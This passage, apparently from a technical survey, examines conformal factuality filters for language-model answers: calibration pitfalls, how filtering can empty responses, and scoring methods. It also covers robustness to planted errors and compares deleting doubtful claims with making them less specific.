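In the simple model with random scores, suppose a team calibrates on many responses with a coarse splitter that produces one false claim per response. For a 90% target, the threshold is 0.90. The team then switches to a finer splitter that turns each error into four false claims. All four fall at or below the threshold with probability 0.9^4, so only 66% of the filtered responses are error-free. If the team instead calibrates with the fine splitter and switches to the coarse one, about 97% are error-free, but the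 filter deletes more than necessary.

A team could make this mistake by calibrating on claims that people extracted and then using an automatic splitter. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared human splits with ChatGPT's on 277 sentences. The number of claims differed for 66 of them (24%), with ChatGPT producing more claims for 48 and fewer for 18. Even when the counts match, the claims may be worded differently enough to change the scores.

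"The same splitter" means the same procedure throughout, including the model version, the prompt and its examples, the amount of context and any checks on the claims. The splitter can be random as long as its settings stay the same. In the multi-hop study by Rehman and Yeh, the system tries up to three times if it can't read the splitter's output. Calibration must include any such retries and a rule for what happens if they all fail. If a team leaves failed cases out of the calibration set but still answers such prompts after deployment, the guarantee doesn't cover those answers.

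When the splitter changes, the team can keep its calibration prompts and responses, but it has to split the responses again, score and judge the new claims, and recalculate the threshold. If it compares several splitters by how much text each preserves, it should use separate data for the comparison and calibrate only the one it chooses. Otherwise it might favour a splitter whose threshold was low by chance, and the standard proof would no longer apply.

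## Do filtered answers remain useful?

A factuality guarantee limits how often a filtered answer contains an error, but not how much the filter deletes. Suppose someone asks when Edda Marwick was born. At α = 0.2, the claim filter from the worked example returns a short biography that is entirely true but omits the date, so it doesn't answer the question.

### How weak scores empty an answer

Because empty responses count as error-free, a filter with weak scores can meet its target by deleting nearly everything, including most of the true claims. A simple model shows how high the cost can be. Assume that the scores of true claims and of false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, that scores are independent, and that the calibration set is large. These are the shares of true claims that survive:

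| AUC of the score | 90% target, one false claim per response | 90% target, three false claims | 95% target, three false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 50% | 38% |

The best claim scores Bouchard and colleagues found for biographies had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80. With three errors per biography, filtering with such a score would remove about three quarters or more of the true claims. The columns also show that the filter can keep more true claims if the model makes fewer errors, even if the score stays the same. Kuwahara and colleagues likewise name score quality and the prevalence of false claims as the two factors that determine how much a filter can keep.

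### Measuring what survives

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a study from March 2026, uses several measures of usefulness alongside the success rate. It calls an answer "sufficient" if it contains enough correct information for a reader to infer the answer to the question.

| Question | True claims kept | False claims kept | Original answer sufficient? | Filtered answer sufficient? |
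|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 0 of 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 of 6 | 0 of 1 | Yes | No |
| C | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | Yes | No |
| D | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | No | No |
| E | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | No | No |

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Responses without a false claim, including empty ones | 4/5 = 80% |
| Non-empty rate | Responses that keep at least one claim | 3/5 = 60% |
| Factuality among non-empty answers | Non-empty responses without a false claim | 2/3 = 67% |
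| Power | True claims that survive | 8/20 = 40% |
| Sufficient correctness | Filtered answers that are sufficient | 1/5 = 20% |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, out of the questions where the original answer was sufficient | 1/3 = 33% |

This filter meets an 80% target, but only one user in five can work out the answer. The last measure separates the filter's failures from the model's. The filter deleted what the user needed in B and C, but the original answers in D and E were already inadequate, and a filter could not have fixed them because it can only delete.

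Sufficient correctness equals the conditional measure times the share of original answers that were sufficient (here 33% × 60% = 20%). The conditional measure must therefore be equal or higher, as the study found in every test. The gap was wider for mathematics problems and Google searches than for biographies, so inadequate original answers were a bigger part of the problem in those two tasks.

Sufficient correctness doesn't penalise errors. An answer that gives the right date and three false details would pass, so the measure is only useful alongside a measure of factuality.

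### Filtering with the right reference at hand

The study used the *FActScore* biographies, 1,050 MATH problems and 1,000 questions from Natural Questions. In most of the scoring experiments, GPT-5-nano wrote the answers, and models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families scored the claims.

The conditions were favourable because both the model that wrote the answer and the one that scored the claims received a reference text, which the researchers assumed to be relevant and accurate. For mathematics, a model wrote this text, summarising the definitions and theorems needed for the problem without giving the solution. A system that has to search for its own sources would sometimes find the wrong ones.

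Even so, every scoring method kept few true claims from biographies at high targets, and many of the filtered answers were empty. Some changes to the scoring helped:

- Showing the reference to the scoring model raised power and the non-empty rate, especially at high targets.
- Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ones. One likely reason is that with only two possible scores, the threshold can't separate a response's more certain claims from the rest of those rated "yes".
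- Averaging several ratings of the same claim brought consistent gains. Asking the model to reason step by step or to quote its evidence did not.

Using a larger scoring model did not reliably help. Scores improved with model size in the Llama family but got worse in the Qwen3 family. At a 95% target, the filtered answers were sufficient as often with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as with the 32-billion-parameter one.

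On biographies, the small entailment models mentioned earlier matched or beat the language models' confidence ratings. One of them, DeBERTa, has only 184 million parameters. The study reports that gpt-oss-20b uses more than a hundred times as much computation as DeBERTa, but the study's own estimates for a single call give a factor of 29 for gpt-oss-20b, 67 for Qwen3-8B and about 300 for DeepSeek-R1. The reported figure may be higher because large models that rate each claim several times use more computation than a single call.

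On the MATH problems, however, confidence ratings kept more true claims than the entailment models did and left fewer answers empty. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* also found that ratings by a model with access to the reference generally had the highest power, while entailment scores let through the fewest false claims when researchers planted some. So the choice of scoring method depends partly on whether missing a false claim or losing a true one does more harm.

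In retrieval systems, a filter can also use how well each passage matched the query. According to *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025), this preserved 60% more high-quality claims in biographies and 20% more in answers about medication, at the same level of reliability. These gains are relative, so a filter that had kept 20 good claims out of 100 would now keep 32 in biographies or 24 in answers about medication.

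Improving the original answer may be more worthwhile, because no filter can restore what the model left out. Every model tested gave sufficient answers more often when supplied with the reference text. On biographies of rare subjects, the reference text brought Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

### Calibrating on another model's claims

Checking claims by hand is expensive, so a team may want to reuse a calibration set that someone else has labelled. The March 2026 study tested this by using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims to set thresholds for three small open models. It compared these thresholds with ones calibrated on 50 of each model's own answers.

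Success rates could fall below the target with the borrowed claims, particularly when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on mathematics. Some entailment scores seemed to withstand the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but only by deleting many more true claims. They were less robust with Llama 3.2 3B.

The test probably changed the judge and the splitter as well as the model. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas the study usually used GPT-5-nano as the judge, and GPT-4 had split its own responses into claims. Part of the shortfall could come from these differences. This matters little to a team that wants to borrow a calibration set, since it would usually face all of these mismatches together.

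When a model runs in a different configuration from the one used for calibration, the harm is hard to predict. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) measured the coverage of conformal prediction with matching and mismatched configurations. Coverage was generally close to the 90% target when the configurations matched. When they didn't, the same kind of change could be fairly harmless for one model family and clearly damaging for another, so a successful test on one model is weak evidence about other models.

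### Planting plausible errors

In another test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, but left the calibration set unchanged. A language model wrote each replacement, using the question and the reference text to make it plausible. Its instructions included the example "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The model then judged whether it could have made the same mistake itself as the one it had just written, and if not, it tried again.

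As the share of replaced claims rose from 0% to 10%, 25% and 50%, the success rate fell sharply. On mathematics problems, where changing one number is enough to create an error, the drop was already steep at 10%. Setting a very high target raised the success rate again but also removed many true claims.

A few such claims can sharply reduce a filter's success rate. Suppose a filter succeeds on 90% of responses and keeps 40% of the true claims. If someone adds one false claim to each response and it scores like a true claim, it will also survive 40% of the time. Assuming independence, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. With two added claims, it falls to 32%.

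Calibrating on data that contains similar errors can restore the guarantee. The researchers replaced 25% of the claims in the test set and 10%, 25% or 50% of those in the calibration set. At 10%, the success rate was still far below target. At 25%, it returned to the target, but many more answers were empty. The calculation above also explains the empty answers. To succeed on 90% of responses, the filter can let through at most 10% of the planted errors, and if true claims have the same scores, it can keep at most 10% of them too.

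Conformal guarantees don't cover errors added after calibration, so the first result doesn't contradict the theory. The scores' poor performance on the planted claims is more troubling, because the reference text was available to check them against. Similar claims could appear in a deployed system without an attacker, for example if a model update introduced a new kind of convincing mistake.

The labels in all these experiments have limits. On a sample of 200 claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with each of two graduate students 76.5–77% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73%). Disagreement on about a quarter of the claims is large when the target allows errors in only 5% or 10% of responses.

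### Questions that require several searches

Some questions need facts from more than one document, and the result of one search determines what to look for next. In their September 2026 study of this setting, Rehman and Yeh let a system search up to three times before it answered and filtered its claims. They used 60 questions from each of three question sets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing in each of 100 random splits. Before filtering, 56–76% of the answers were fully supported. These are the results afterwards:

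| Model and question set | Non-empty, 90% target | Non-empty, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 61% | 22% | 8% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 67% | 32% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 51% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 52% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 32% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
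| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 78% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

All six systems met the 95% target when empty answers counted as successes. The worst case was GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, where raising the target from 85% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 46% to 10% without making those answers more reliable. At the lower target 74% of them were fully supported, and at the higher one 72% were. The 72% is an average of the rates from separate splits, and it overstates the overall rate. Across all responses, 96.4% counted as successes and 90.3% were empty, so only 6.1% were both non-empty and fully supported, which is 63% of the non-empty answers.

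The score is a plausible cause, because it measures relevance more than truth. With only 30 calibration responses, the 95% threshold also depends on a single response.

In their October follow-up, where the model itself decides whether to search again, Rehman and Yeh also published the unfiltered results in full. Multiplying the non-empty rate by the share of those answers that were fully supported gives the approximate share of all questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer:

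| Model and question set | No filter | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 81% | 71% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 62% | 43% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 84% | 67% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 71% | 68% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 64% | 42% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 67% | 64% | 57% |

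For GPT-6 Luna on TriviaQA, a 95% target reduces flawed answers from 15% of questions to 2–3%, but it also reduces fully supported answers from 85% to 49%. The filter loses about three fully supported answers for every flawed one it avoids, which might be sensible for questions about drug doses but not for trivia. For Llama on the same questions, it avoids about three flawed answers for every fully supported one it loses, because a third of Llama's original answers were flawed and the filter could often remove the unsupported claims and keep the rest.

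In these figures, a shortened answer counts the same as a complete one. In the Llama example, the filter kept only 39% of the claims. The adaptive methods described earlier can keep more text at a given target, but they also measure success by how many claims they keep.

### When one claim is the answer

Counting claims gives a botanist's birthplace the same value as her date of birth, even if the user asked only for the date. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues examined this problem in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). In one of their examples, the question is how many planets the solar system has. An answer that names and correctly describes all eight planets but gives their number as nine will still score well, since most of its claims are true.

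GPT-4o wrote paragraph-length answers to 6,733 questions. It then produced two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information wrong. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first version drops the opening sentence, which names the Apache, and the second changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in that sentence.

Their alternative, VITAL, has a model label each claim in the answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, without considering whether it is true. VITAL then checks only the vital claims. It also uses a separate list of vital facts, drawn from source documents, to test whether the answer leaves any of them out. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

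| Measure | Original answer | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims: share supported | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims: share supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital facts from the sources: share included | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers that omit a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

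The second column matters most for claim filtering, because deleting the key claim produces this kind of answer. The share of supported claims hardly changes when the filter removes the answer to the question. The share of vital claims that are supported also stays about the same, because it covers only the claims still in the text. Detecting the loss requires a measure with an independent list of what the answer should contain.

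VITAL is an imprecise detector of wrong key information. It flagged an unsupported vital claim in 90% of the answers with wrong key information, but also in 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of these flagged unaltered answers may contain real errors. In others, GPT-4o, which labelled and checked the claims, may have made mistakes.

The method is also less useful for open-ended requests. For prompts such as biographies, the model labelled an average of 11 of 29 claims as vital, compared with 4 of 22 for single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. When key information in an open-ended answer was wrong, the share of vital claims that were supported fell only from 83% to 75%.

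### What an importance-weighted guarantee would require

A guarantee could take importance into account by giving each claim a weight. One possible loss is

(total weight of false claims kept) / (total weight of all claims in the original response).

Suppose the user asks for Marwick's date of birth, so the claim that gives it gets a weight of 10 and the other seven claims get 1 each. Keeping the wrong date of birth then accounts for 10/17, or 59%, of the total weight, while keeping the false claim about the medal accounts for 6%. If all claims were weighted equally, each error would account for 12.5%.

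The denominator doesn't change when the filter deletes claims, so a stricter threshold can never increase this loss. Conformal risk control can therefore limit its average directly. Dividing by the weight of the *retained* claims would better reflect what the reader sees, but calibration would then have to test each threshold separately, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues did.

A simpler option is to promise that

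P(some retained vital claim is false) ≤ α.

Each calibration response's safe threshold is then the score of its highest-scoring false *vital* claim, and the usual ranking argument applies. For Marwick, the safe threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.55, because the false claim about the medal no longer counts. The filter could keep more text, but it would allow errors in the details.

An empty answer satisfies both promises, so a designer who wants useful answers also needs to limit how often the filter deletes a key claim that was true. Tightening either limit makes the other harder to meet. Suppose each question has one key claim, the model gets it right 75% of the time, and the score has an AUC of 0.8. In the bell-curve model from the start of this section, a filter that leaves a wrong key claim in the answers to only 10% of questions deletes a correct one in 13% of questions. Reducing the 10%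 to 5% raises the 13% to 27%. If the designer can accept neither deletion rate, no threshold will work, and the system needs a better score or a more accurate model.

The choice of weights is the least settled part. Wanner and colleagues tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but they consider this unrealistic in most cases and don't settle on an alternative, since the right weights may depend on the user and the type of question. For the guarantee to hold, the designer would have to fix the weighting procedure before calibration and use the same one afterwards, as with a splitter. The procedure could use the question and the wording of the claim, but not the judge's verdict, which doesn't exist for new responses. The guarantee would then be based on that procedure's measure of importance, even if the user disagrees with it.

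When a question has a single key claim, the vital-claims promise is close to ordinary abstention, because the system either gives the answer or withholds it, whatever else it says. The system could also state the key claim less precisely, for example by giving only the year of Marwick's birth.

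## Is it better to delete an uncertain claim or to say something less specific?

A filter could give only the year of Edda Marwick's birth, 1871, instead of deleting the exact date. Replacing a claim with a less specific one is called coarsening. The new claim is true whenever the original is, so it is at least as likely to be true, and it keeps part of the information.

Mohri and Hashimoto explain the idea with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose a model names the wrong town and then backs off in steps:

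| Step | Answer | Birthplaces that would make it true | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Springfield, Illinois | Any in Springfield | No |
| 1 | Illinois | Any in Springfield, Chicago or elsewhere in the state | No |
| 2 | The United States | All of these, and Hodgenville | Yes |
| 3 | No answer | Any | Counts as true |

Each answer is compatible with more birthplaces than the one before. The answer at step 2 is the first that is compatible with the true birthplace, so the safe level for this question is 2. Calibration then works as it does for deletion, with safe levels in place of safe thresholds. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers both deleting claims and making them less specific, but they tested only deletion in their experiments.

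Deletion can't improve this answer because it consists of a single claim, and removing that claim amounts to abstaining. A user who wanted to know whether Lincoln was born in America would miss a correct answer that the model could have given.

A model could also keep the claim and add a word such as "possibly". In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) object that people interpret such words differently and that it is unclear how other software should treat a hedged claim. They prefer an unhedged statement that is vague enough to be safe.

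### Finding a vaguer answer

Their method, conformal linguistic calibration, is designed for short answers. It uses the model's own alternative answers to decide how to make a statement less specific:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times. GPT-4o lists the distinct answers, and the method counts how many samples match each one.
2. Start with the most common answer, then add the others to the set in order of similarity.
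3. At several stages, have GPT-4o write a statement that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.
4. Use calibration questions to choose how many of the 100 samples the statement must cover.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that is unsure when Brexit happened. Suppose 50 samples say 2020, 30 say 2016 and 20 say 2019. The method adds 2019 before 2016 because it is closer to 2020, even though it is less common. It might produce these statements:

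| Answers in the set | Samples covered | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | Brexit happened in 2020. |
| 2020, 2019 | 70 | Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. |
| 2020, 2019, 2016 | 100 | Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020. |

If calibration requires at least 60 samples, the user gets the second statement. Adding answers in order of frequency would have grouped 2016 and 2020 without 2019, and few natural statements describe such a set.

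The prompt for step 3 presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored answers it recognised as false, so its statement did not reflect all the first model's answers.

The guarantee has the same form as the one Quach and colleagues give for sets of responses, except that it limits how often a single answer is wrong. Calibration tests each possible number of samples separately because GPT-4o's statements may not become steadily weaker as samples are added. One of the researchers checked 53 statements by hand and found that about 91% of the answers a statement was supposed to cover did fit it, but 19% of the answers that fit it were not supposed to be covered. These mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee, because calibration measures how often the final statements are wrong.

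Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen because they were hard for GPT-4. On both, accuracy met the guaranteed minimum and stayed close to it, so the method didn't make answers much less specific than the target required. For comparison, they let the model abstain when its most common answer appeared in too few samples. Coarsening gave much higher accuracy on SimpleQA than abstaining did, and the model still answered every question.

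That comparison depends on how the two methods were matched. For example, it pairs a system that abstains on half of the questions with one whose statements cover half of the sampled answers on average. The two systems don't necessarily lose the same amount of information.

Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model can be more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions was 38.2%. The judge accepted any relevant answer consistent with the reference, however general, so the small model could score higher without knowing more than GPT-4o. When asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, Llama's most common answer was Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguest version of the answer was "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which could describe several cities.

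To measure this loss, they estimated how surprising each statement would be to someone who knew only the question. Statements became steadily less surprising as they covered more samples. When they simply asked Llama to rewrite its answer until it was confident enough, the rewrites were often uninformative and their level of detail was hard to control.

Like other methods that rely on agreement between samples, this one can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If Kyiv appears in all 100 samples, no setting would make the statement vaguer. This limits the accuracy that the method can guarantee, because it can't return an empty response as a deletion filter always can.

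Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama to do the rewriting in one step. The training data contained 3,770 examples from the two question sets, each with a required confidence level from "guess" to "certain". When they applied this model to claims from biographies, a larger share of the claims was supported, and the share rose with the required confidence. The untrained Llama didn't reliably follow the same instructions. The original guarantee doesn't apply here, because it was calibrated on short questions and with a different procedure.

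### A ladder for each claim

Selective Abstraction applies coarsening to long responses. The same language model carries out every stage:

1. **Generation:** write a response.
2. **Splitting:** divide it into claims, each with one piece of information about one entity.
3. **Abstraction:** rate every claim from 0 to 100. For each claim below the threshold, write a ladder of increasingly general versions, rate those too, and choose the most specific version that exceeds the threshold. If none does, delete the claim.
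4. **Reconstruction:** merge the chosen versions into a coherent text.

The model is given the original claim's rating when it rates the more general versions, and is instructed to score any version implied by the original at least as high. A date is typically generalized from the day to the month, then the year, decade and century.

Here is how it might treat the three claims that the 0.75 threshold removed from Marwick's biography, with invented scores for the new versions:

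| Original claim | More general versions | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 4 March 1871 (0.55, false) | Born in March 1871 (0.68); born in 1871 (0.83) | Born in 1871 (true) |
| Described two species of alpine moss (0.60, true) | Described species of alpine moss (0.72); described species of moss (0.80) | Described species of moss (true) |
| Won the Carrow Medal in 1912 (0.70, false) | Won the Carrow Medal (0.74); won a medal (0.82) | Won a medal (false) |

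Deletion would remove all of these claims and leave the biography free of errors. Coarsening recovers two true statements but also a false one, "won a medal". As in the earlier example of a finer splitter, this vaguer error raises the biography's safe threshold from 0.70 to 0.82. A threshold calibrated for deletion is therefore not valid for coarsening, and the team must run the whole coarsening procedure on its calibration responses.

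Goren and colleagues promise only a small share of unsupported claims, and their pooled calibration can overstate how reliable that promise is.

### How much information does a vaguer claim keep?

To compare coarsening with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a way to give partial credit. They measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type).

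For the claim that Alan Turing was born in London, the entities are people. They took the counts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which listed 12,352,844 people. Of these, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England:

- Born in London: I = 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39.
- Born in England: I = 1 − log(135,340)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.28.

Replacing London with England thus keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. A claim that is true of everyone, such as "Turing was a person", has an information value of 0. The information in a response is the sum of the values of its distinct claims.

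These values are rough because Wikidata is incomplete and covers some groups better than others. Goren and colleagues compared the values for 500 statements with estimates by an AI agent that could search the web. The correlation was 0.75, but the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the gap between the values for London and England. The measure is probably more reliable for totals over many claims than for a single claim. Like a count of claims, it doesn't account for what the user wants to know.

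### Results against deletion

They tested five models on 183 biographies from *FActScore* and 76 prompts from LongFact, a benchmark of open-ended questions on 38 subjects. For each threshold, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept. The area under this risk–coverage curve summarises the result, and a lower area is better. These are the areas multiplied by 100:

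| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, coarsening | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Coarsening did better than deletion for every model on both benchmarks. On average, the area was 20.7% lower for biographies and 13.2% lower for LongFact. The advantage didn't depend on asking the model for its confidence. With scores from token probabilities instead, the area for gpt-oss-120b's biographies was still 27% lower than with deletion.

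A lower area doesn't mean that the text is reliable. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims were unsupported. At a threshold that kept 68% of the information, 38% of the claims were still unsupported, and when the method kept only 18% of the information, 17% were.

Simpler forms of coarsening gave mixed results. One asked the model to answer at a level of detail that suited its uncertainty. At the same amount of information, its share of unsupported claims was 12 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. Another asked for a single revision of each doubtful claim instead of a ladder. It came much closer, and Selective Abstraction improved on its areas by only 7–8% on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting claims one at a time, with the ladder adding less.

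Selective Abstraction's extra steps take time. In a test on ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 281 seconds per response with the method and 109 seconds without it, even though the ladders ran in parallel.

### Abstention, deletion and coarsening on the same drafts

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, compared three options on the same responses. For each claim, the system could show the original, show a single less specific version or delete the claim. GPT-5.4 wrote drafts for all 2,280 LongFact prompts, and the drafts contained 11,705 claims. The scores combined a language model's judgement of the evidence with simple features such as shared words and names.

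| Method | Claims shown | Supported among those shown | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Abstention | 7,365 | 98.3% | 63% | 0.607 |
| Deletion | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92% | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86% | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 94% | 0.913 |
| Coarsening, perfect scores | 11,056 | 100% | 94% | 0.936 |

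Specificity is the average score over all the claims in the drafts, where a claim scores 1 if it is kept as written, 0.6 if it is replaced with a coarser one and 0 if it is deleted. Utility is calculated the same way, except that any claim shown without support scores −1.

Abstention clearly did worst, because it discarded more than a third of the claims to reach about the same precision as the other two. Deletion and calibrated coarsening differed only slightly. The published figures imply that each kept about 10,820 claims in their original form. Coarsening also kept roughly 260 more in a less specific form, of which about 245 were supported and 17 weren't.

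The weight of 0.6 given to a coarse claim is a choice. If a coarse claim were worth as much as the original, the gain in utility over deletion would be about 0.020 instead of 0.011. With the same output, coarsening would have higher utility than deletion unless the weight fell below about 0.07. The penalty for unsupported claims matters more. If the penalty for showing one were about nine times the value of a supported original claim, deletion would have the higher utility. A penalty that large could be reasonable in medicine.

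The additional errors are also a disadvantage of coarsening if the guarantee is that a response contains no errors. Coarsening leaves 150 unsupported claims, so up to 6.6% of the 2,280 responses could contain one. Deletion leaves 133, which lowers the maximum to 5.8%.

The gain is small partly because GPT-5.4's drafts contained only about 900 unsupported claims, and partly because few of those claims had a supported coarse version. The selector in the row for perfect scores uses the coarse version whenever it is supported and the original is not, which happened for only about 250 claims. For the other 72% of the unsupported claims, the coarse version was also unsupported, so deletion was the only safe option. A longer ladder might have included a supported version of some of them.

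Calibrating the thresholds mattered more than choosing coarsening over deletion. With fixed thresholds, the system coarsened about 2,100 claims, although only 900 of the originals were unsupported. More than half of the coarsening was therefore unnecessary, and utility was lower than with deletion.

Huang and colleagues use two thresholds, one for original claims and one for coarse versions. For each pair of thresholds, they compute an upper confidence limit on the share of shown claims that are unsupported. They keep the pairs with a limit below 10% and choose the one with the highest utility. They do not claim a full conformal guarantee, and the stated 95% confidence doesn't carry over to the selected pair because they use the same calibration data to test all the pairs and choose one. The 10% cutoff was also easy to meet, because only 7.7% of the claims in the unedited drafts were unsupported.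 The utility score therefore probably influenced the choice of thresholds more than the cutoff did.

### True but useless

The most common objection to coarsening is that it can make a statement too general to be useful. At the strictest threshold in the published examples, Cukor's biography includes the statement that he was an older adult at the end of his life. The model is instructed to leave out vague and trivial statements when merging, but it kept this one. For a question about social media in 2035, the strictest version is a single sentence saying that users will meet online and interact with software.

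Whether a less specific answer is useful depends on why the person is asking. "Born in 1871" is enough to place Marwick among the botanists of her time, but not to fill in a form that asks for her exact date of birth. Knowing only that a drug dose is below one gram would be useless to a nurse and possibly dangerous.

There is some evidence that moderate coarsening doesn't make responses less useful overall. Goren and colleagues asked language models and people to compare original responses with coarsened ones. Both groups generally preferred the coarsened ones, though the strength of the preference varied with the model that wrote the response. The comparison didn't include responses with claims deleted, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer coarsening to deletion.

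A designer could limit vagueness, for example by deleting a claim if the only version that passes the threshold is less specific than a decade or a country. For questions with a single answer, the system could abstain when its answer would be less specific than the user requested.

### When the ladder is wrong

The language model may also generalise the wrong part of a claim, because it writes the alternatives itself. Changing "Springfield, Illinois" to "Illinois" makes the answer about Lincoln less specific but keeps the error. Selective Abstraction asks the model to generalise the detail it is least sure about, which helps only if the model has some idea where its mistake is. The sampled answers in conformal linguistic calibration offer more guidance. If some of them give Kentucky, the method can write a statement that includes both states.

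Replacing a term with a more general one can also make a claim stronger. "Marwick never visited Paris" does not imply "Marwick never visited France", and "all alpine mosses are edible" does not imply "all mosses are edible". A method that replaces terms without checking that the original claim implies the new one could turn a true claim into a false one.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 ladders by hand. In 96.2% of the steps, the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it. In 2.6%, the step changed a different part of the claim, and in 1.2% the new version didn't follow. If faulty steps occur independently, about one ladder in seven contains at least one, and raising the threshold there could replace a true version with a false one. Mohri and Hashimoto's definition of a safe threshold allows for this. The guarantee still holds if the judges check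 the versions that the system would show, although faulty ladders make the filter stricter.

Merging the chosen claims into a response can still introduce errors. Goren and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to check whether 500 merged responses preserved the chosen versions of about 24,400 claims. It classified 95.6% as fully preserved, 2.0% as having lost some detail and 2.1% as missing. Only 46 claims, or 0.2%, had a changed meaning, but they would affect 9% of the responses if each were in a different one. The check didn't look for statements that the merger had added.

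Coarsening works best for dates, quantities and places, because they have natural levels of detail and the error is often in the finest one. If the doubt is about whether an event happened at all, as with Marwick's medal, a less specific version usually repeats the error. A designer who promises error-free responses could therefore coarsen doubtful details of these kinds and delete other doubtful claims.

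## Can an answer made only of true claims mislead?

An answer made only of true claims can mislead in two ways. Readers may infer something false that none of the claims states, and the number attached to the answer may lead them to expect more than the guarantee covers. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, call content misleading if it is factually correct but implies something false or unsupported. One of their examples is "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers will assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, both claims are true but that assumption is false. A claim filter could easily produce this sentence, because a judge would approve each claim and the merging step would only have to join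 them with "and".

In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantics from pragmatics. Whether a statement follows from the evidence depends on what it means, while whether it misleads depends on what readers infer from it. They warn that splitting a text into claims can preserve its truth but lose those inferences.

### What deletion leaves out

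In one example from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, filtering removed the other people a name could refer to. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people: the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, a Texas politician, an American football player and a screenwriter. It said it was hard to give details without knowing which one the user meant. The filtered answer has two sentences, which describe Sleepy John Estes as a blues guitarist, songwriter and vocalist and give his birth and death years. According to Mohri and Hashimoto, the original contained many falsehoods, so the filter had good reason to delete some of it. But a user who wanted the football player gets a short biography of someone else, and the word "Sleepy" is the only sign that the name is ambiguous.

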